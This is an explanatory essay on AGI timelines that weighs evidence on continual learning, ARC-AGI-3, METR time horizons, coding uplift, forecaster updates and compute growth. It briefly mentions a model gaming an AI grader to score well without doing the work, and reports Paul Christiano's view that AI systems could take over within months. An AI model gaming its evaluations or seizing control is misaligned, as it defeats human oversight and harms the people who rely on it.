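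That question was about method, not dates. Someone can believe that scaling alone will fail and still expect AGI by 2030, if companies find the missing ideas while they scale. They have found such ideas before. About two years after GPT-4, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason through problems with checkable answers. The survey also dates from early 2025, before any of the results below.

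The case for a late date also requires a claim about how long the missing ideas will take to find. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a forum essay, is the most pessimistic on this point. It lists six problems, including continual learning, data efficiency and reliability, argues that language models have made no progress on any of them, and concludes that nobody can predict when basic science will solve them.

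Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work, told Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025) that the remaining problems were tractable but difficult. Ten years felt about right to him after some 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail. He also recalled two or three "seismic shifts" in the field over that time, or one every five to seven years. Nobody knows how many more shifts of that size AGI needs. At that rate, it could come in the early 2030s if it needs one, while the 2040s become more likely if it needs three.

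### Learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models make poor employees because they do not improve with practice. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use them to tidy transcripts, pick clips and co-write essays, and rated the results five out of ten. A human editor who starts at that level gets better over several months by noticing small things, but a user can only try to improve a model by rewriting its instructions. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes.

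Models do adapt within a session. When Patel rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and explained why, its later suggestions improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Some tools compress a long session into a written summary so that work can continue. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, sometimes undid an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

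He guessed that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. That December he wrote, again for the Dwarkesh Podcast, that companies would probably release something called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

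Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that the gap was one of degree. People learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, could do the same for a model. It works less well because models judge their own work unreliably and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt said both weaknesses were shrinking. He also thought that models were usually held back more by getting confused or managing the work badly, which was mostly why in 2025 they could not match a software engineer given three hours. 80,000 Hours reported that by July 2026 models were completing software tasks that take a professional a full day. That fits Greenblatt's diagnosis better than Patel's, at least for software.

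*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* reproduces a sharper argument from Patel's December essay. AI companies pay suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that there is little reason to pay for this if models will soon learn such things for themselves, and that AGI is not close if they won't. But a company might reasonably buy the environments for next year's revenue and expect to stop needing them in 2029. It might also cover most office work this way without ever building a model that learns for itself, since a skill taught once is available to every copy of the model.

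### Learning from few examples

Patel used Llama 3, a Meta model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), to illustrate how little a model retains from training. The 70-billion-parameter version stores about 0.07 bits in its parameters for each training token. When it reads a token during a session, it adds about 320 kilobytes to its temporary memory, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy compared what a model knows from training to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and what it holds during a session to working memory. An employee needs knowledge that is both detailed and lasting, but present models mostly offer one or the other.

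Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this fundamental.

People's advantage in learning from few examples may still not delay AGI much. Greenblatt estimates that a person's brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, while companies would soon use 10^27 in a single training run, over 3,000 times as many. If a model could learn as efficiently as a person on the same amount of computation, a run of that size should produce something vastly superhuman almost at once. Greenblatt therefore expects companies to automate AI research before their models match human learning efficiency, by compensating with more data and practice.

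### Generalising to unfamiliar problems

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests in 2019, has long argued that AI companies mistake memorised skill for intelligence. The tests are puzzles that people find easy and that a model cannot solve by recalling something similar. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, models up to GPT-4.5 grew enormously while their scores on the original test rose to only about 10%, compared with over 95% for people. In the talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

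In March 2026 Chollet's foundation, ARC Prize, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and even the aim. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which divides the number of actions a skilled first-time human player took by the number the AI took, and squares the result. An AI that needs 100 actions where the person needed ten gets 1% for that level. People had solved all 135 games, but no leading model reached 1%. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

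| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The July score comes from TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the perfect score from ARC Prize's *Results*, and November's standard score from ARC Prize figures that Zvi quotes. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long sessions, much as Patel's coding tool did.

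The standard setup is the fair way to compare companies because it treats every model alike. But the adapted result is better evidence of whether the ability exists, because people playing the games remember what they were just thinking, and a customer would use whatever memory the developer provides. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that memory made far more difference than reasoning effort, and that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup even with reasoning effort set to "none".

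In that setup, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says it had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even once AI could solve the games. It considers the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but doesn't call Astra AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

Two details favour the sceptics. First, the adapted run cost almost $19,000, or at least $139 a game even if it covered all 135, while ARC Prize paid people about $18 for each game they completed. On these games, Astra would therefore fail the LEAP panel's condition that AGI cost at most five times as much as human labour, though such costs usually fall quickly. Second, skill at similar puzzles does not guarantee skill at these games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous set of puzzles, but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.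 Even so, Chollet designed ARC-AGI-3 to expose a basic weakness, and the gap closed in about six months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such gaps last for decades.

The psychologist Gary Marcus has made a broader version of Chollet's argument for over twenty years. He points out that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and data, are observed trends that can end, as Moore's law did. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) contrasts this point with the claim by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company was 70–80% of the way to AGI. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (mid-2026), Marcus ruled out AGI this decade.

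Marcus was relying on a definition that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had given in January. It requires a system to have every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. Hassabis said then that such a system was five to ten years away, but a few months later he said 2030, give or take a year. Marcus preferred the January estimate. The definition is much stricter than most forecasters', and AI could transform the economy without ever inventing a new genre of art.

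### Reliability over long tasks

Karpathy based his "decade of agents" forecast largely on the progress of self-driving cars. He had a nearly perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, yet in late 2025 he still considered self-driving unsolved. He calls the work between a good demonstration and a reliable product a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last.

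Errors compound over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step task succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%, and a 1,000-step task succeeds 37% of the time. Each extra nine of reliability therefore lets an agent complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate. Karpathy recalled that Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years. At that pace, it would take five to eight years for agents to progress from hour-long tasks to tasks of 2,000 hours, a working year. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that an agent never catches its own mistakes. An agent that tests and repairs its code can complete long tasks even if its individual steps are much less reliable.

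Patel objected that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now already have when they are given a new job. Karpathy was not sure how much of this they have, but he granted that software is far easier to change and deploy than anything physical. He insisted, though, that employers will want very high reliability in production code too, because a mistake there can leak millions of people's personal details.

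Andrej Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* (2026) reports his view that they crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. In one case, an agent working alone finished in 30 minutes what would have been a weekend project three months earlier. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work*, he also said that agents still needed human direction, judgement and oversight. His reversal concerned programming, where agents were already strongest, so it doesn't refute his ten-year estimate for a general digital employee. It does suggest that a steady gain of one nine of reliability every two years is a poor guide to progress in software.

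### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack a working picture of how the world behaves. Animals learn by watching what normally happens, and can then imagine the result of an action before taking it, whereas a model that learns to predict text has mostly read descriptions of the world. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes systems that predict a simplified representation of what comes next and use it to plan. They would not predict every pixel of a video, because most details, such as the flutter of each leaf, are unpredictable and irrelevant. LeCun has since left Meta to build such systems at his own company.

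Astra worked out each game's mechanics from its observations alone, wrote them down in a compact notation of its own, and used them to plan sequences of moves. This is a world model in LeCun's sense of something that predicts the results of actions, and a language model produced it. But a game with fixed rules and discrete moves is much simpler than a kitchen, where objects slip and nobody can write down the full state of the room.

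Physical work remains AI's clearest weakness. In January 2026 Hassabis said that AI was still "way off" matching elite human control of the body. Karpathy notes that a newborn zebra runs within minutes because evolution built in most of that skill, whereas AI developers have no equivalent starting point. Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck in 1986, yet in October 2025 Karpathy described Waymo's fleet as small, uneconomic and dependent on remote staff.

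This weakness delays the automation of all labour, but it need not delay a system that speeds up most scientific research from a data centre, or AGI as the LEAP panel defines it, since that definition leaves out physical work.

### Why mathematics and code came first

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported that month that he had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that its *GPT-6 Astra* scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.

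These results are strong evidence that language models do more than imitate what they have read, since nobody had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for them to copy. The results do not meet Hassabis's standard of posing a great conjecture, because Riemann had already posed this one. Mathematics also suits present training methods unusually well.

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a model attempts a problem many times, and a program, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, marks each attempt. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This can run continuously without a human. A developer can also generate new problems automatically and make them harder as the model improves, so practice material does not run out.

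Most office work lacks one or more of these advantages. Patel pointed out that an agent may have to use a computer for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job properly, and that there is no large archive of computer use to learn from, as there was for text. OpenAI ran into the problem early, when its Universe project tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Karpathy, who worked on the project, says the agent clicked almost at random and rarely earned a reward, so it learned very little. Companies now train such agents successfully because they start with a language model that can already identify what a web page is for.

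A better starting point can make a hopeless learning problem manageable, but the model still needs feedback. A company that changes its pricing may wait a year to learn whether it was right, and by then a competitor or a recession may have affected the result. Running a thousand copies of the model does not help much, because the company has only one set of customers. A developer can have another AI mark the work instead, but a model trained against that marker may learn to get high marks without doing the job well. This is why Greenblatt stresses self-assessment that stays accurate even when a model is trying to score highly on it.

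### How AI performs on messy work

No test fully captures messy work, so the best available evidence comes from tests of computer use and office tasks, and from a few long-running experiments. The table compares GPT-6 Astra's scores in September 2026, taken from OpenAI and from Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

| Test | Task | Score |
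|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build working attacks on software | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve advanced mathematics problems | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automate a workflow of several steps | 41.4% |

The sceptics would predict this order, but the percentages are not on a common scale, and 41% on a very hard test may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. The rate of improvement is better evidence, and scores have risen much less on computer use than on games. Between GPT-5.6 Sol in July and Astra in September, the score on OSWorld, which tests computer use, rose from 65.7% to 72.6%, while the standard score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Astra did also cut the average time for an OSWorld task from 75 minutes to 40.

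Patel's essay includes a prediction that tests this. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him to expect agents by the end of 2026 that could reliably use a computer to prepare someone's taxes, which would include searching their email, chasing missing invoices and filing the form. Patel gave even odds of AI doing this for his small business by 2028. An agent that fails more than a quarter of OSWorld's tasks is not reliable enough to file taxes alone, so Patel's later date looks more likely on September's figures, though newer models may fail less often.

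In a July 2026 review for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin uses some unusual experiments to assess how AI handles work that lasts weeks. They include simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Wiblin concludes that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks, and he counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting. However, a café produces very little data, and its failures may come from poor tools or missing permissions as well as poor judgement.

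Brockman said in 2026 that AGI would arrive within a couple of years and still be "jagged", but that even its weakest performance would be good enough for almost any intellectual task on a computer. When Astra launched, he suggested that people might later date AGI's creation to about that time. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers and benchmark creators warn that the record scores reflect heavy prompt optimisation rather than true general intelligence.

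If skill on checkable tasks carries over only weakly to other tasks, companies will have to automate office work one occupation at a time, building practice environments and collecting feedback for each. That could easily last through the 2030s, which resembles the gradual automation Besiroglu expects. Patel thinks the wait could be even longer, because computing power cannot keep growing at its recent rate after about 2030. If the missing ideas have not been found by then, he expects the chance of AGI in any given year to fall sharply.

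AI research may be an exception. Much of it consists of writing code and running experiments that produce a number within hours or days, so it is closer to mathematics than to managing a café. One *AI 2027* co-author made this point in reply to Patel's June essay. He agreed that AI still lacked the ability to learn on the job and that this might take until 2032 at the normal pace of research, but he gave even odds of it by the end of 2028 because he expected AI to be doing much of the research by then. Choices about which experiments to run are harder to check, and his date depends on AI becoming good at those too.

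## The case for transformative AI before 2030

Most people who expect transformative AI this decade think AI companies will automate their own programming and research first, and that the automated researchers will then solve most of the remaining problems. Few of them think AI is about to master every office job, so the case for a date before 2030 depends on how soon AI can do AI research. The best evidence on that comes from software tasks, where progress has been among the fastest.

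### Four drivers of progress

Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, attributes recent progress to four drivers. The oldest is pretraining, in which a company trains a larger model on more text, which gives it broad knowledge. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then teaches the model to reason. More computing power at answer time lets it work through a problem at length before replying. Agent software gives the model tools and files and runs it in a loop, so it can execute a program, read the error message and try again.

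The drivers build on one another. A model that makes a mistake every few steps gains little from an hour of thinking until it learns to catch its mistakes. Having four drivers also makes a general stall less likely. When Chollet said in 2025 that pretraining had plateaued, companies were already getting large gains from reinforcement learning. Later, better software around GPT-6 Astra gave it a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 without any change to the model.

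In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd estimated that existing trends, if they continued, would probably lead to something like AGI within three to four years. He thought it could take one or two years if progress accelerated.

### How METR measures time horizons

Forecasters quote METR's time horizon more often than any other measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times their successful attempts took. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the task's length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve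 gives the agent a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The person is a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, not an employee who already knows it. An AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

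| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours or more |

The figures for GPT-4, o1 and Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last figure comes from Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The other two come from METR's January 2026 revision, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 after METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks.

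METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. The January revision gave a similar long-run figure of 196 days, but it put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The horizon grows less than fourfold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

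The 80% horizon has also risen quickly. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's figure of 25 minutes for GPT-5. Todd gives one hour for Opus 4.6, and METR's estimate for Mythos Preview in May was 3.1 hours. Todd had called this a key thing to watch, saying beforehand that Mythos should reach about six hours if it represented six months of progress in two. METR's estimate was only about half that, but tripling the horizon in two months still amounts to nearly five months of progress at the 89-day rate.

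METR's test is now close to its limit for the best models. Even after the January revision, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the length of the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its true horizon could be from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

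METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks requiring judgement than on coding.

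### Whether progress has accelerated

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared four measures of progress. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checked how well they predicted later models' results. It found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of the four: METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks.

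A pair of straight lines fit all three measures best, one for models that reason before answering and one for models that don't. (The horizon is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means steady doubling.) Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, from a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

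Two straight lines imply that progress sped up once rather than continuously, and the faster pace may not last. Reinforcement learning used a small share of companies' computing power in 2024, so they could increase it very quickly. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow no faster than companies' total computing power, and the doubling time could rise back towards seven months. However, Epoch found that some steadily steepening curves fit individual measures about as well, so its data cannot rule out continued acceleration.

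Part of the apparent speed-up may come from the way METR converts task length into difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons without assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models made the easier jump between GPT-4 and o1, which must have made the trend in those years look steeper.

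This cannot explain the growth that followed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, and Opus 4.6, released a year later, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The horizon therefore doubled roughly every hundred days, on the harder part of the scale.

The growth rate is also more reliable than the horizons themselves. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in those estimates could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have had stronger testers on the harder tasks, a possible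 bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time as well.

### Which horizon would count as automation

Predicting a date from the trend requires a threshold, and nobody knows the right one. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon required for Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The table starts from Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in April 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

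| 80% horizon required | Date at 89 days per doubling | Date at 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2027 | 2029 |
| One working year | 2028 | 2031 |
| Three working years | 2028 | 2032 |
| A hundred working years | 2030 | 2034 |

At the fast rate, Kokotajlo's lower threshold changes the forecast by less than five months. Returning to the old doubling time changes it by almost three years, even if his lower threshold is right. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* questions whether any finite horizon would be enough. An AI might complete enormous, perfectly specified tasks and still be poor at deciding which tasks are worth doing.

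Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon will eventually grow faster than exponentially. Todd describes the usual argument that it will, which is that tasks of several months need the same planning and error correction as tasks of several weeks, so an AI that has learned to do the shorter ones should soon manage the longer ones. A reader replied that junior programmers who handle multi-week tasks well are not automatically as good as senior ones at guiding a project that lasts years. People usually make that transition through years of experience, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for an AI.

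### Test tasks and real work

The horizons apply mostly to software. METR (2026) found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. Marcus adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the chart contains no evidence about 95% or 99%. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects the same at higher success rates. It has not measured the 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks.

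Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program can score every task, that none involves working with other people, and that few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR acknowledges that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole.

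The strongest evidence against the early dates comes from inside the AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compares METR's trend with data from Google and OpenAI on how AI performs in their own work. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the METR trend were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The usual reply to the objection that AI struggles with messy work is that it only has to automate AI research, but that does not help here, because this is the work AI companies do.

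Much of that gap may come from whose working time is measured. An outsider can need up to ten times as long as a company's own engineers, who know the code, to do the same job. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. A constant gap would also matter little to timelines, since even a 33-fold difference is only five doublings, or 15 months at the recent rate.

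But Naam finds that the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than the METR trend. If that continues, the doubling time on real work is well above 89 days and the early dates are wrong. Four months is short, though, and researchers may be giving AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate on tasks of a given length.

METR's November update included some tasks where judgement matters. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the same month that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

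Other evidence suggests that AI does better at research judgement when it can check the result. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the ability to choose which experiments to run. Those tests also used problems with verifiable answers, so they don't contradict METR's findings.

### Extrapolating uplift

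The AI Futures Project now gives most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, which avoids having to choose a time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* presents a simple version with three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift at the leading companies was 2x, meaning that programmers worked twice as fast with AI. The model tracks the excess over 1x, since 1x means no help, and he thought this excess was doubling every five months. He estimated that uplift would be 20x at the Automated Coder milestone.

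The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028.

| Change to one input | Date of Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 4x | September 2027 |
| Present uplift 1.2x | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 1.04x | April 2030 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | November 2027 |
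| Doubling time 12 months | November 2030 |
| Threshold 32x | September 2028 |
| Threshold 100x | May 2029 |

The 4x figure comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The range of 1.04x to 1.2x comes from a METR study of software developers. METR thought its figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The full AI Futures Model gives a median threshold of 32x.

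A sceptic who changes only one input must assume almost no initial uplift, double the doubling time or raise the threshold above about 275x to move the date into the 2030s. Moderate changes to all three move it further, with an uplift of 1.2x, a doubling time of ten months and a threshold of 32x giving September 2032. A date in the 2040s requires something like an initial uplift of 1.04x, with the excess over 1x doubling every 18 months.

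The doubling time is the input most worth disputing, and the evidence for it is weak. Anthropic's staff reported that their coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

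Todd doubts the 4x figure because the survey was informal and over-represented the people who use AI most, and because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He cites Greenblatt's estimate of about 1.6x for researchers' productivity. The Q2.5 update argues that the growth rate should still be right unless the exaggeration has been growing. But the exaggeration could easily have grown as coding agents became popular and companies encouraged staff to use them.

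By October, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If their coding uplift were really that large, the same formula would predict Automated Coder around February 2027. The predicted date can therefore move by more than a year depending on whether forecasters take such answers literally or discount them heavily.

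The project also anchored its model to time horizons and to revenue, and its team was surprised that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and already had rough expectations. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but acknowledge that they may have favoured their existing views without realising it.

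### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. By April 2025, when it published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an explosive acceleration in AI progress had shifted from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The forecasts had moved later by January 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

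In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues brought these medians forward to mid-2028 and mid-2030. They had switched to METR's revised horizons and shortened their estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to between four and four and a half. They also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting earlier dates for automated research. In August they moved the medians earlier again.

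| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland thus gave a 10% chance that AI companies would still prefer human programmers to coding AIs in late 2070, even though the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress. He extended his distribution beyond the model's because the model might have unknown flaws and data might run short. He had learned to do this from the previous model, when his instinct was to add more than a year to its result. He now thinks the later date was closer to the truth. Halstead also thought the model was too confident and cut its nearly 90% chance of Automated Coder by January 2035 to 80%.

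In November all the forecasters shortened their timelines much further, saying that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributed most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

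The forecasters supported the new date with several simple extrapolations. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation pointed to late 2027. Staff's own reports of uplift gave the latest date, mid-2028. None of these methods accounts for further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, so the forecasters think the true date could be earlier. But most of the methods use recent data from Anthropic, and if its progress this year was unusual, those estimates will all be wrong in the same direction.

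The forecasters also reran their main model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. But in August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. The result therefore depends on a small and unusual share of the simulations from a model that had just been badly wrong, and the forecasters have not settled on an explanation for the error. The median date was later when they also required the futures to match a smaller speed-up in May.

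Zvi, who also expects AI to advance very quickly, agreed in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasts should move earlier, but worried that some people were overreacting to the evidence. He thought many of the changes were months overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace of development. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, and said it would be surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

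## Whether computing power can keep growing: chips, electricity and construction

Developers have multiplied the computing power behind their best models several-fold every year since 2020, and no industry can grow that fast for long. If AI progress depends on that growth, AI will either reach a given milestone soon, while computing power is still growing quickly, or take many years longer. Patel expects the yearly chance of AGI to fall sharply after about 2030 for this reason. Someone who accepts this argument can take every result of 2026 seriously and still think there is a substantial chance that AGI arrives in the 2040s.

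Spending on AI computing power cannot keep growing at its current rate indefinitely. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), annual spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output, and the largest cloud companies have been raising their budgets by about 70% a year. If total spending grew at that rate, it would equal all of today's world output in about nine years.

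### How fast computing power is growing

Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (last updated 5 November 2026). The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 and took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Companies disclose little about their newest models, so larger runs have probably taken place since. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would imply a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by mid-2026. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, uses a similar figure of 4 × 10^27 for a model trained in 2026.

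Training compute has grown because companies use more chips, use better chips and train for longer. They have nearly exhausted the gains from longer training. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year, but that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. A company that starts later can use better chips and methods, and may finish with a better model. On current trends, the leading runs will reach nine months around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster.

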